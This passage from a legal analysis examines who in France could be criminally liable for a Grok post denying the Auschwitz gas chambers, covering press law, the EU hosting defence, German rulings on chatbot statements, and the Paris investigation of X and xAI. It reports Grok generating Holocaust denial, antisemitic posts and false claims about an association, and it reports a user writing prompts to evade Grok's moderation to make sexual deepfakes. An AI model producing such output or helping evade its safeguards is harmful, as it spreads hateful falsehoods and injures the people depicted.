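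Directors answer as principal offenders only for a message that was fixed before it reached the public. A recorded programme meets this condition, since the director could have checked it, but a remark on live television does not. It is unclear whether Grok's reply does. The software finished the text before posting it, so the text was fixed for a moment, but nobody could have reviewed it in that time. The defence would argue that the condition exists to protect people who had no chance to review a message. Prosecutors might answer that xAI chose to publish without review and should not benefit from that choice.

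If there is no director to prosecute, the author comes next, followed by the producer. Anyone who took the initiative of setting up an online service where people exchange views counts as a producer in French courts. In 2011 the Constitutional Council limited this rule, holding that a site's creator or moderator is not criminally liable as its producer merely because of a user's message that they did not know about before it went online. Otherwise the law would presume guilt and give the accused no way to rebut it. Grok's replies are not messages from users, so the decision does not settle whether a producer is liable for them. But the same objection would arise if a court convicted someone over machine-generated text they had never seen.

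Producers who leave illegal text online after learning of it are in a weaker position. In 2011 Julien Sanchez, a far-right politician, let other people's hateful comments about Muslims stay on his public Facebook page. He asked commenters to watch what they wrote but did not delete the comments, and French courts convicted him as the producer. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction had not violated his freedom of expression. One person could easily monitor his page, but not Grok's account. Still, the case means people in France can commit a press offence by failing to remove words they did not write.

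Prosecutors can also pursue accomplices. Article 121-7 of the criminal code defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps prepare or commit an offence, gives instructions for it, or provokes it through a gift, promise, threat, order or abuse of authority. Courts normally require a positive act rather than inaction. There must also be a principal offence, but the person who committed it need not be identified or convicted.

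### Why the companies have an exemption

Under Article 121-2 of the French criminal code, a company is usually criminally liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. But Article 43-1 of the press law and Article 93-4 of the 1982 law exclude corporate liability for press offences. A French court therefore should not be able to convict X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp or xAI of contesting crimes against humanity over a post from November 2025.

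The Paris prosecutor nevertheless asked the judges to place all three companies under formal investigation. The request probably includes the companies because it covers eight other items, such as the unlawful collection of personal data and the distribution of sexual deepfakes, for which the press-offence exemption does not protect them. Prosecutors might argue that the exemption should not cover text that no person wrote, but they have not done so in their public statements. The government's bill of July 2026 would allow courts to convict companies of Holocaust denial, which suggests that courts cannot do so now.

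The case over the Auschwitz post therefore needs an individual defendant. A court must ask what a particular person knew, and can't instead add up what various people at xAI and X knew.

### The user who asked

Grok posted its reply only because a user asked it a question, but the user neither chose Grok's words nor published them from Grok's account. As Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien paraphrased it, the question was leading but did not order or instruct Grok to deny the murders, so it would be difficult to treat the user as an accomplice.

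The answer would be different if the user had told Grok to write a text denying the gas chambers. A court could then reasonably treat the user as the author and Grok as the tool. The full wording of the user's question therefore matters, and investigators should be able to get it from X.

The user could also be liable for the question itself. French courts punish denial disguised as doubt or historical inquiry, and someone whose account praises Hitler would find it hard to claim innocent curiosity. But this would be a separate case about the user's own post. The convicted denier whose post began the thread, and anyone who republished Grok's answer with approval, could also face separate cases over their own posts.

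### xAI and the neutral-tool argument

A company that makes a chatbot can argue that it supplies a neutral tool, like a word processor, and that anyone who uses it to break the law is responsible. xAI took a position close to this in July 2026, when it sued one of its own users for the first time. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported that xAI had filed the complaint in a federal court in Texas against a South Carolina man already facing charges of sexually exploiting minors.

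According to xAI, the man opened several accounts under false identities and wrote requests designed to evade Grok's moderation systems. He allegedly used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the consent of the people in them. If this is true, he is responsible for the images, but xAI could still share responsibility if its safeguards were inadequate. As Clubic noted, the suit raises the question of whether the user or the developer is responsible for what an AI produces.

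The argument is weaker for the Auschwitz post. No published account suggests that the user needed false identities or tricks to get the reply. Unlike a pen, Grok added its own claims about ventilation and cyanide and published them under xAI's product name. xAI also decides what instructions Grok receives, and after the MechaHitler episode in July 2025 it attributed Grok's antisemitic posts partly to lines in those instructions, so it is hard for the company to describe Grok as neutral in every respect.

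Even so, a poor analogy does not make anyone at xAI guilty. The employees who wrote the system prompt or trained the model loosely contributed to the reply, but an accomplice must knowingly help with an offence. Telling a model to distrust the media does not amount to telling it to deny the gas chambers. After Grok's antisemitic posts in May and July, xAI's staff had good reason to expect more. But failing to prevent a foreseeable offence is usually negligence, and Holocaust denial requires intent.

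Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they found messages showing that someone at xAI had seen Grok deny the Holocaust in tests and released the model anyway, or had decided to leave the Auschwitz post online. No such messages are public.

### Musk and Yaccarino

French criminal law holds people responsible only for their own acts, so executives are not automatically liable for their companies' offences. *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), an analysis by the Paris law firm DDG, explains that an executive may be personally liable for decisions, omissions or organisational failures within their authority or control. DDG adds that investigators are examining how much control senior managers had over the systems in question, and whether somebody ran X in practice without holding the formal position.

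When the prosecutor's office summoned Musk and Yaccarino in February 2026, it described them as the platform's *gérant de fait et de droit*, its manager in fact and in law. This most likely means that Musk was the manager in fact and Yaccarino the manager in law, though Hendrix applied both terms to Musk. On the first reading, the description does little to connect Yaccarino with the Auschwitz post. She had already left X when the post appeared, so she cannot have been the platform's publication director at the time.

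Musk's position is less clear. A company's legal representative is the publication director of its service, and the prosecutor's statements do not name the person who held that position at X or xAI on the day of the post. Controlling a company without formally representing it may not be enough to make someone its publication director. The role of producer depends less on formal titles, and prosecutors could argue that Musk, who founded xAI and controlled X, fits it because he took the initiative of putting a chatbot into public conversations on X. They would still have to answer the Constitutional Council's objection to convicting producers for words they did not know about.

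Nathalie Tehio, the president of LDH, has argued that Musk is responsible because of the lack of moderation at X. This argument does not require proof that he wanted Grok to deny anything. It also covers a point that the neutral-tool argument omits, which is that a company that supplies a tool to the public and runs the platform where its output appears can remove that output. The Auschwitz post stayed online for at least 42 hours.

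This argument is fairly persuasive morally, but in criminal law it applies only once the accused knew about the post. Before then, poor moderation is an organisational failure, and Musk's general knowledge that X had few moderators would not count as knowledge of this post. After that, prosecutors could draw on the Sanchez case, but they would need to show when Musk personally learned of the post and that he could have had it removed sooner. The press coverage and the Auschwitz Memorial's public complaint make it plausible that he heard about it by Wednesday evening, but they do not prove it.

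X's public statements so far do not address these distinctions. After police searched its Paris office in February 2026, the company called the allegations "baseless" and denied wrongdoing, Hendrix reported. Musk called the search a "political attack".

### What the prosecutor's wording may imply

The prosecutor's office has described the denial offence in two ways. On 3 February 2026, the Parquet de Paris (2026) listed it as "contestation de crime contre l'humanité (négationnisme)", without saying how anyone had taken part. In the same list, it used *complicité* for possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images. On 7 May, it again used *complicité* for those images, but described the denial as "facilitée par l'intelligence artificielle Grok" (facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok). The office did not explain its wording in either statement, so any conclusion drawn from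 it is interpretation.

The February wording could mean that prosecutors saw somebody at X or xAI as the principal offender. The denial came from the platform's own chatbot, whereas users can upload abuse images themselves, which would make the people running the platform at most accomplices. The February statement slightly supports this reading, because it attributes the spread of denialist content to "le fonctionnement de Grok", the way Grok worked, without mentioning users. But a list of offences names crimes and not necessarily each suspect's role in them. Sexual deepfakes also appear in the list without the word *complicité*, although users requested those.

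The May wording is harder to interpret. *Facilitée* echoes the criminal code, which describes an accomplice as a person who has knowingly facilitated an offence. Grok is not a person and so cannot be an accomplice. The phrase might therefore mean that a person committed the offence with Grok's help. If that person was the user, the people who supplied Grok could be accomplices, but only if they helped knowingly. If that person was a manager, Grok was the means of publication.

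Another possible explanation is that the prosecutor's office only wanted to tell journalists which part of the case concerned Grok. This seems the most likely one, since Article 24 bis contains no separate offence of denial facilitated by artificial intelligence. The formal request that opened the judicial investigation on 6 May is a better guide than a press release.

Some reports made the wording look clearer than it is by describing the denial offence as complicity, a word the prosecutor's office did not use for this offence in either statement. Hendrix's summary of the February statement listed all the offences, including denial, under alleged complicity. Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) referred in May to "complicity in denying crimes against humanity". Readers could conclude that prosecutors had already decided that someone else was the principal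 offender, which they have not said.

### Whether X is a host

X has a possible defence outside French press law. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects hosts, which are services that store information provided by their users. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, if it acts quickly to remove the content once it finds out. This protection covers both criminal and civil liability. French law also specifies that hosts are not producers under the 1982 law, so the people who run a host cannot be held liable as producers.

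X would have difficulty relying on the DSA's protection for hosts, which covers the storage of information *provided by* a user. The user only asked a question about Auschwitz, and Grok supplied the answer. If a service supplies a text itself, it is not merely hosting someone else's speech.

X could reply that xAI, which operates Grok's account, is a user like any other, which would make X the host and xAI the speaker. This is the best version of the defence, because the two were separate companies on the day of the post, but it has two weak points. First, Article 6 does not protect a host when the user acts under its authority or control. X and xAI had the same parent, although it is debatable whether a sister company is under X's control. Second, the EU's Court of Justice held in L'Oréal v eBay (2011) that a service can lose the protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge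 of the content or control over it. X built Grok into its service and invited users to call on it in threads.

X could be liable even if it was a host, because a host must act once it knows about illegal content. If X received a precise complaint on Monday evening, leaving the post up until at least Wednesday evening would be hard to defend. If the first such complaint came on Wednesday, removing the post that night or the next day might be quick enough. If X was not a host, prosecutors would still have to find an individual who fits the order of liability.

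### What German courts have decided

A German court has already ruled on a false statement by Grok. On 6 August 2025, the chatbot answered a user on X with a list of organisations in Germany that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that, according to Grok, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked for an injunction.

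On 23 September 2025, Hamburg's regional court granted an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). The published decision omits the defendant's name, but the law firm Hogan Lovells identifies it as xAI in its case summary, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. The court held the operator of the account responsible for statements the AI generated there, because the operator had at least adopted them as its own (*zu eigen gemacht*) by presenting them on its account.

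The court also rejected the idea that readers do not take a chatbot's posts as statements of fact. Grok itself described its answers as based on facts, so users were likely to give them special weight. Users could give the Auschwitz post the same weight because of its technical vocabulary.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. The court decided without an oral hearing and explained why the operator was liable in only a few sentences. xAI had the chance to respond but submitted nothing about whether the claim was true. The court did not discuss the DSA's protection for hosts.

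LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026, deals directly with that protection. The case concerned the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for a German publisher together with the word for "scam", the summary linked the publisher and a related company to dubious business practices. The AI had confused the two companies with other firms.

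Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites and that users could check the links. The court disagreed because the summary organised and reworded the material and included claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. It also began with "Ja" (yes), confirming what the search had suggested. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so the court treated the summary as Google's own statement. Google was doing more than hosting and could not rely on Article 6. It was responsible for a false statement in the summary even if users could check it elsewhere.

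This reasoning fits Grok closely. In the Auschwitz post, Grok also began by agreeing with the user and drew its own conclusion from unnamed "independent analyses". If a summary with links to its sources is the company's own statement, a reply from the company's own account should be too. However, it is not clear that the Munich court would hold a company liable before anyone complained. The court left open whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained to Google and Google had failed to check.

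Both rulings are civil decisions by lower courts in urgent proceedings, and neither binds a French judge. More importantly, a German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding anyone at fault. The rulings therefore help determine whose statement Grok's reply was, but they do not help a French prosecutor prove that a particular person knowingly denied the Holocaust.

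### The reports of August 2026

In August 2026, reports circulated that French magistrates wanted to deny X the status of a host. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026), an article on the technology site iPhoneSoft, described a widely shared claim that several magistrates hoped to treat the platform as a joint author of offences in its users' posts. The article added that, in theory, this could lead to much heavier penalties or even to the blocking of X in France.

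The claim remains unconfirmed. Godard attributed it to press reports and presented it as a possibility, and it may have started as a remark or a proposal. The prosecutor's statements of February and May do not mention the idea. The word "magistrates" in the reports does not necessarily mean that the investigating judges had such a plan, because the French *magistrats* includes prosecutors as well as judges.

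Lawyers were already discussing whether platforms count as hosts. Wery (2026), in *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l'hébergeur*, observed in February that the courts were taking a harder line on the question. In March, Wery (2026), in *Les réseaux sociaux peuvent-ils encore prétendre être des « hébergeurs » ?*, asked whether social networks that make money by holding people's attention can still claim to be hosts. If they cannot, the consequences would go far beyond Grok, since X could become answerable for hundreds of millions of its users' posts.

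The case over the Auschwitz post does not require such a radical step. A judge could treat X as a host for what its users write but not for what its own chatbot writes. That would also be easier to defend under EU law, which overrides national law if the two conflict.

### The regulatory route

Regulators can act without finding a guilty individual. The DSA requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. The DSA defines illegal content partly by member states' laws, so Holocaust denial that breaks French law can count.

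The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties against the largest platforms. It does not have to show that anyone at X read the Auschwitz post. It can find a breach without proving any state of mind, but it can impose a fine only if the breach was at least negligent. The company itself can be negligent, for example by failing to prepare for a likely kind of error. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* notes that fines can reach 6%, which under the DSA means 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

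In November 2025 the French authorities also alerted Arcom, the country's regulator for broadcasting and online platforms, to suspected breaches of the DSA. Arcom can gather evidence and pass a complaint on, but it could not itself have fined X over the post. The company that provides X in the EU is based in Ireland, so the Irish regulator supervises most of its ordinary duties, and only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties.

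The Commission reacted within days, contacting X by 20 November about Grok's reported denial of the gas chambers (Newman, *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*, 2025). Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said X was obliged to act against the risks relating to Grok (Reuters, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*, 2025). He called the chatbot's output "appalling" and contrary to Europe's fundamental rights and values.

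On 19 September 2025, two months before the Auschwitz post, the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about antisemitic content Grok had generated in mid-2025, according to a Commission announcement carried by IT-Online. X therefore already knew that its main EU regulator was concerned about this type of failure. That could support a finding of negligence if the Commission decides that X did too little in the meantime.

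On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks, a lack of transparency about advertising, and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern Grok. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

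The European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X had sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing Grok's features. The DSA requires such a report when a new feature is likely to have a critical impact on a platform's risks.

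The announcement emphasised the sexualised images that Grok had generated in large numbers around the new year, including possible child sexual abuse material. It did not mention Holocaust denial. The proceedings cover illegal content in general, so the Commission could consider the Auschwitz post as further evidence of poor risk management. It could also decide the case on the images alone. National regulators have been unable to act on the same suspected breaches since the Commission opened its proceedings.

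The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reported that none of the three annual reports X had published on its systemic risks mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She argued that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, the separation between X and xAI would help X less than it might in a criminal court, because X would have had to assess Grok's risks whichever company built it.

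Vergnolle also cited reported internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that figure is right, the understaffing is the kind of organisational failure the DSA addresses directly, but a French prosecutor would struggle to use it to prove one person's intent.

X may argue that its general systems for handling illegal posts already covered Grok's replies, or that it could not have foreseen the harm. The second argument would be hard to defend for antisemitic content after July 2025. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had approved X's plan to comply with EU rules. Under the DSA, such a plan follows a finding of non-compliance, so it presumably relates to the December 2025 decision and does not close the Grok case.

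The Commission has meanwhile begun applying the DSA's strictest rules to a chatbot in its own right. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reported that the Commission had added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the services large enough to be subject to them. The rules could already apply to Grok because it operates on X, which the Commission designated as a very large platform in April 2023, several months before xAI released the chatbot.

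## The investigation, from the first complaints to the investigating judges

The investigation of X began with complaints about the algorithm that decides which posts X's users see, ten months before Grok published the Auschwitz post.

### The complaints about X's algorithm

On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports alleging that somebody was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. One came from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official at a French public institution, according to a July 2025 press release by the Paris prosecutor (Beccuau, 2025).

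The member of parliament, Éric Bothorel of President Emmanuel Macron's party, complained, according to Hendrix, that X was offering a narrower range of voices, that outsiders could not tell why it had changed its algorithm, and that Musk was personally intervening in how it was run. The official, a director of cybersecurity, said a "major modification in the algorithm" had led to a surge of hateful content.

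The prosecutor's office spent six months checking these claims with help from French researchers and public institutions. On 9 July it handed the investigation to the national gendarmerie, a police force with military status. Beccuau named two suspected offences, both committed by an organised group: tampering with the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. Parliament aimed these offences mainly at hackers, and the question of whether a company can commit them by changing its own algorithm is largely untested.

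The investigation opened in January 2025, according to a later statement by the Parquet de Paris, though some accounts date it to July. In July, the gendarmes took over the investigation and the public learned which offences they were looking into.

X denied all the allegations, calling the investigation politically motivated and Bothorel's accusations "completely false". It also accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. X said the authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and for real-time data about all users' posts. It refused, saying it was protecting its users' data and its own right to due process, and questioned the motives of the researchers who were to examine the algorithm. Bothorel replied by asking whether X believed itself above French, European and even American law.

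A suspect may reasonably object to an expert who seems hostile, and a request for data about every post is very broad. But the refusal kept investigators from testing the original suspicion, and the prosecutor has published no findings about the algorithm. The refusal also suggested that investigators could have trouble getting Grok's internal records later, since Musk's companies would have to supply those too.

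### How the Auschwitz post reached the file

The Paris prosecutor's office announced on 19 November 2025 that it had added the post to this investigation and would examine how the AI worked. The office did not need to open a new case because its cybercrime section already had a file on X, with gendarmes assigned to it.

That evening three ministers said they had reported Grok's posts to the prosecutor: Roland Lescure (economy), Anne Le Hénanff (AI and digital affairs) and Aurore Bergé (fighting discrimination). They acted under article 40 of the code of criminal procedure, which requires public authorities and officials to tell the prosecutor about any serious offence they learn of through their work. Some English-language reports placed the article in the criminal code, which is a separate law.

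A report under article 40 does not oblige a prosecutor to investigate, but three reports from ministers make it easier for Musk to argue that the government was behind the case. The prosecutor would have had good reason to act without them, because the post appeared to be an offence and had a million views. Published accounts do not establish whether the ministers' reports arrived before or after the prosecutor's decision.

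The ministers also referred the posts to Pharos, a police portal where anyone can report illegal online content. Its staff can pass reports to investigators or ask platforms to remove content. Their records could help establish when X first received an official notice about the post, which is one of the main unknowns about its deletion.

On 20 November, LDH and SOS Racisme announced their joint complaint. They said they were also preparing their own report to Pharos and a referral to Arcom, the French regulator. The prosecutor had acted the day before, so the complaint added to an investigation that already covered the post.

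The two associations argued that Grok's denial was predictable. They blamed X's algorithms for spreading hateful content and conspiracy theories, criticised the lack of moderation, and noted that in July Grok had named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hatred". The argument is fair, but it does not show that anyone intended the denial. Their statement also attacked Musk as a supporter of the far right, which X could cite as evidence that its accusers have political motives.

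Prosecutors added Holocaust denial to the investigation in November 2025. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) gives this date and reports that they also added complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images that month. Some later accounts, including Noude's, wrongly say that prosecutors added Holocaust denial only after they searched X's office in February 2026, but the prosecutor's statement on the day of the search already listed the offence.

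### What prosecutors say they found about Grok

The case grew again in January 2026, after Grok generated sexualised images of real people on request. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok had produced about three million such images in eleven days. Around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed on 2 January that it would investigate the images, after French lawmakers complained.

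From then on, most public discussion of Grok in the case was about images. The Reuters explainer of 20 April 2026 gives the fullest account of what prosecutors say they found. Prosecutors allege that Grok let users create sexualised images, including of children and of victims of a fire at the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, and generate hate speech or content glorifying crimes against humanity. Experts they consulted believe that safeguards could have prevented this.

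The experts' opinion is the closest thing to a public result of the examination promised in November, but it contains little detail. The prosecutors did not name the experts or describe the safeguards, and the opinion seems to cover images and text together. It is much more plausible for images, because a service can refuse to undress people in photographs, while Holocaust denial in technical language is hard to filter.

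Even if the experts are right about the Auschwitz post, their opinion would not prove what any individual knew. It could help prosecutors indirectly, for instance if somebody at xAI had proposed a suitable safeguard and a manager had rejected it after reading examples of Holocaust denial from Grok.

Prosecutors also said that during 2025 X replaced an outside tool for detecting child abuse images with its own system, and that its reports about France to the American clearing house for such material fell by 81.4% between June and October. They said X had failed to provide basic information about its subscribers in several investigations of hate speech and antisemitism. If X did the same in the investigation of the Auschwitz post, investigators may not know who asked Grok the question.

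### What an examination of the AI would need

To reproduce the post, an expert would need the records of the original exchange, including the full input and the exact version of the model. To test whether a safeguard could have prevented the post, the expert would run the original input many times with xAI's filters as they were on 17 November, then repeat the runs with the safeguard added. The expert would also need to test the safeguard on ordinary questions about Auschwitz, because a filter that blocked every mention of gas chambers would have stopped the post but would also block a great deal of accurate history.

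The number of runs matters because a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose the expert runs the input *n* times and never gets denial. The highest underlying rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A handful of accurate answers in a courtroom demonstration would therefore prove very little.

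A criminal court needs to know what people knew, in addition to what an experiment can explain about the software. The judges would therefore want xAI's internal test results, especially any in French, and its records of who changed the system prompt and who approved the change. They would also want the complaints about Grok's earlier antisemitic posts and the messages that staff exchanged while the Auschwitz post was online. Some of this material could disappear with time. xAI has released newer models since November 2025, and an expert cannot rerun a version that the company has not kept.

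The prosecutor's office promised in November 2025 to examine the AI, but it has not said whether it has obtained any of these records.

### The search of X's Paris office

On 3 February 2026, gendarmes from a national cybercrime unit searched X's office in Paris, with officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The prosecutor's office announced the search while it was under way. It also said it was leaving X and would publish its news on LinkedIn and Instagram.

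Associated Press' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation over child abuse images, deepfakes* (2026) noted that Britain's data privacy regulator had also opened formal investigations into how X and xAI handled personal data. The French prosecutor has not published a list of what the gendarmes took. The raided office may have held emails or contracts that show who made decisions at X. It is less likely to have held Grok's logs or the model, because xAI is a separate American company.

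X called the search "staged" and an "abusive act of law enforcement theater". The company denied any wrongdoing, called the allegations baseless, and said the investigation "distorts French law, circumvents due process, and endangers free speech". Musk called the search a political attack. Earlier that day, X's French lawyer, Kami Haeri, had declined to comment.

In its statement on the search, the Paris prosecutor's office described its approach "at this stage" as constructive and said it wanted to make sure that X complied with French law while operating in France. It had summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April so that they could give their side and describe any changes they planned. It also called X employees as witnesses between 20 and 24 April.

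### Musk's absence on 20 April

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came. The prosecutor's office had said two days earlier that absences would not hinder the investigation (Borowski, *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts?*, Euronews). On the day, it told AFP only that it had "noted the absence of those summoned". It has not said publicly whether the employees gave evidence.

Reports differed on whether the two had broken any rule by staying away. Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa, said neither had been obliged to attend. That conflicts with the official guidance from Service-Public, but the police could not force them to attend.

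Musk had sound reasons not to attend the voluntary interview. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, asked why anyone would answer uncomfortable questions and risk arrest when they didn't have to. Legal experts told Reuters that it is better to give a reason for refusing, to avoid the appearance of obstruction. By staying away, Musk gave up a chance to explain how X and xAI handled the Auschwitz post, which neither company had done publicly.

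### The judicial investigation and its nine items

On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office asked investigating judges to take over the investigation, and it announced the request the next day. It asked the judges to place five suspects under formal investigation: X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino. The request lists nine items, some of which combine more than one offence. The table shows each item with the earliest date given for it in the prosecutor's statements and the Reuters explainer.

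| Suspected offence | Earliest public date |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent extraction of data from a data-processing system, as an organised group | July 2025 |
| Falsifying the operation of a data-processing system, as an organised group | July 2025 |
| Complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, and in distributing them as an organised group | November 2025 |
| Contesting crimes against humanity, facilitated by Grok | November 2025 |
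| Distributing sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent | January 2026 |
| Running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group | February 2026 |
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | May 2026 |
| Processing personal data without keeping it secure | May 2026 |
| Breaching the secrecy of electronic correspondence | May 2026 |

Contesting crimes against humanity is the last offence on the prosecutor's list and the only press offence. It carries a maximum of one year in prison. Distributing child sexual abuse images and running a platform for illegal transactions each carry up to ten years when done as an organised group. Most of the case against X would remain if the judges dropped everything to do with Auschwitz.

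The February statement refers to "contenus négationnistes", denialist content in the plural, so this part of the investigation may cover other replies from Grok besides the Auschwitz post, though prosecutors have not identified any.

The announcement of 7 May no longer described the approach as constructive, and the prosecutor was now asking the judges to issue warrants for any suspects who failed to appear. Prosecutors had also asked the judges to summon Musk, which the judges were free to refuse or delay. Several news reports went further than the statement, including Schechner (2026), *Elon Musk summoned to France to face criminal charges*, a Wall Street Journal story which reported that prosecutors were summoning him again.

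Reuters could not immediately reach representatives of Musk or X that day, and Haeri did not immediately respond. Musk reacted by calling French judges "faker than a chocolate euro" and mocking them as queer, according to Statement's *Musk Lashes Out at French Judges as X Faces Investigation* (2026). The investigating judges had only just received the case and had announced no decision about him.

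### The charge that the case is political

Musk and X have said since July 2025 that the investigation is political. They can point out that a member of the president's party made one of the first two complaints and that three ministers reported the Auschwitz post. The investigation has also expanded from X's algorithm to child abuse images, Holocaust denial, deepfakes and data protection, which X may well see as a search for any accusation that might succeed.

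The prosecutor replied in the 7 May statement that the case rests on reports made to the justice system and aims to uphold the law and protect victims online and offline. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because some of those reports came from politicians. But several of the additions to the case followed things Grok did in public, including the Auschwitz post and the images of January 2026, which prosecutors did not have to search for.

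The cybercrime section has also pursued companies unconnected to Musk. The Associated Press story *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity" in spreading child abuse materials* (Petrequin, 2026) lists the French website Coco, the messaging app Telegram and TikTok among the section's targets. The section already had a habit of going after the people who run platforms before it turned to X, and Musk's politics cannot explain those earlier cases. A political motive is still possible in his case, but it is less necessary as an explanation.

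In April 2026 the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders lodged another complaint with the cybercrime section, accusing X of knowingly letting disinformation flourish. It said X had answered its repeated reports with automatic refusals to remove the content. Disinformation is not among the nine items of 6 May.

### The American refusal to help

Much of the evidence about Grok is probably in the United States, where xAI is based, and French investigators have no powers there. They normally ask the US Department of Justice to obtain such evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty the two countries signed in 1998.

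In April 2026 the department refused in a two-page letter from its Office of International Affairs to the French authorities. The Wall Street Journal saw the letter and reported on it shortly before Musk's interview date. According to the letter, France was trying to use criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment. The department called the case "a politically charged criminal proceeding" and said that France was wrongly trying to regulate a social media company's business through prosecution. Musk welcomed the news on X, writing "This needs to stop." The French judicial authorities did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

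The First Amendment argument is strongest for the Auschwitz post, because Holocaust denial is legal in the United States, and weak for child sexual abuse images, which are a crime in both countries. The letter's complaint about regulation through prosecution has some basis, because the prosecutor has repeatedly said that the goal is to make X comply with French law. A French prosecutor could fairly answer that every criminal law is meant to make people comply with it, and that companies have to follow French rules when they do business in France.

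The treaty lets either country refuse a request that would harm its essential interests, so France has no simple way to force the department to reverse its decision. The refusal makes it harder for investigators to get Grok's logs, xAI's internal messages and testimony from its engineers. The companies could still hand over records voluntarily, but X's response in July 2025 gives little reason to expect that.

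The judges may also be able to obtain data through Ireland, where the company that provides X in the EU is based. Under EU rules on electronic evidence that were due to apply from August 2026, a judge in one member state can order a service provider's representative in another to produce stored data, wherever it is kept. An order for the content of communications generally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Contesting crimes against humanity carries a maximum of one year, so the judges could not normally order the production of content for the Auschwitz post alone. They could still order the production of data to identify a subscriber, such as the person who asked Grok the question.

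French prosecutors had written to the American authorities in March about a matter unrelated to the Auschwitz post. Noude dates two reports by Johanna Brousse, the head of the cybercrime section, to 17 March. One went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and the Associated Press reported that the Justice Department had also received an alert. Prosecutors suggested that somebody might have deliberately provoked the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. This theory is speculative, and prosecutors have published no evidence for it.

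### What the judges can do about suspects abroad

French judges can investigate suspects who never enter France, but cannot force them to come. They would begin by summoning Musk and Yaccarino to a first hearing. If either failed to appear, the judges could issue a warrant. French law allows an arrest warrant against a suspect who lives abroad if the alleged offence carries a prison sentence, as all the offences alleged against the individual suspects do.

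When police cannot find the person named in an arrest warrant, French law treats that person as being under formal investigation, so that the judges can finish their work and, if the evidence is good enough, order a trial. The prosecutor probably had this kind of warrant in mind. Schechner reported in May that prosecutors had not yet tried to arrest or detain Musk. They had requested a warrant only if he ignored a summons from the judges.

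Because a company cannot be arrested, the judges would question its legal representative. If nobody with authority to represent it came forward, a French court could appoint someone.

A warrant would mainly restrict where a suspect could travel. Police could arrest the person in France, and France could ask other EU countries to do the same through a European arrest warrant. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least a year, and contesting crimes against humanity only just meets that threshold. A country where Holocaust denial is not an offence could also refuse to hand over the suspect on that charge. The suspected offences involving child abuse images would be a much stronger basis for a European warrant.

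Extradition from the United States is very unlikely. Its extradition treaty with France covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, which excludes Holocaust denial. The treaty does not oblige either country to extradite its own citizens, and the Justice Department has already refused a lesser form of help.

The case of Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, shows what can happen to a suspect who does come to France. Police arrested him in August 2024 as he got off his plane at Le Bourget, near Paris, in an investigation that Brousse led. Judges placed him under formal investigation over alleged crimes on Telegram, and he had to stay in France for more than six months. He and Telegram deny wrongdoing.

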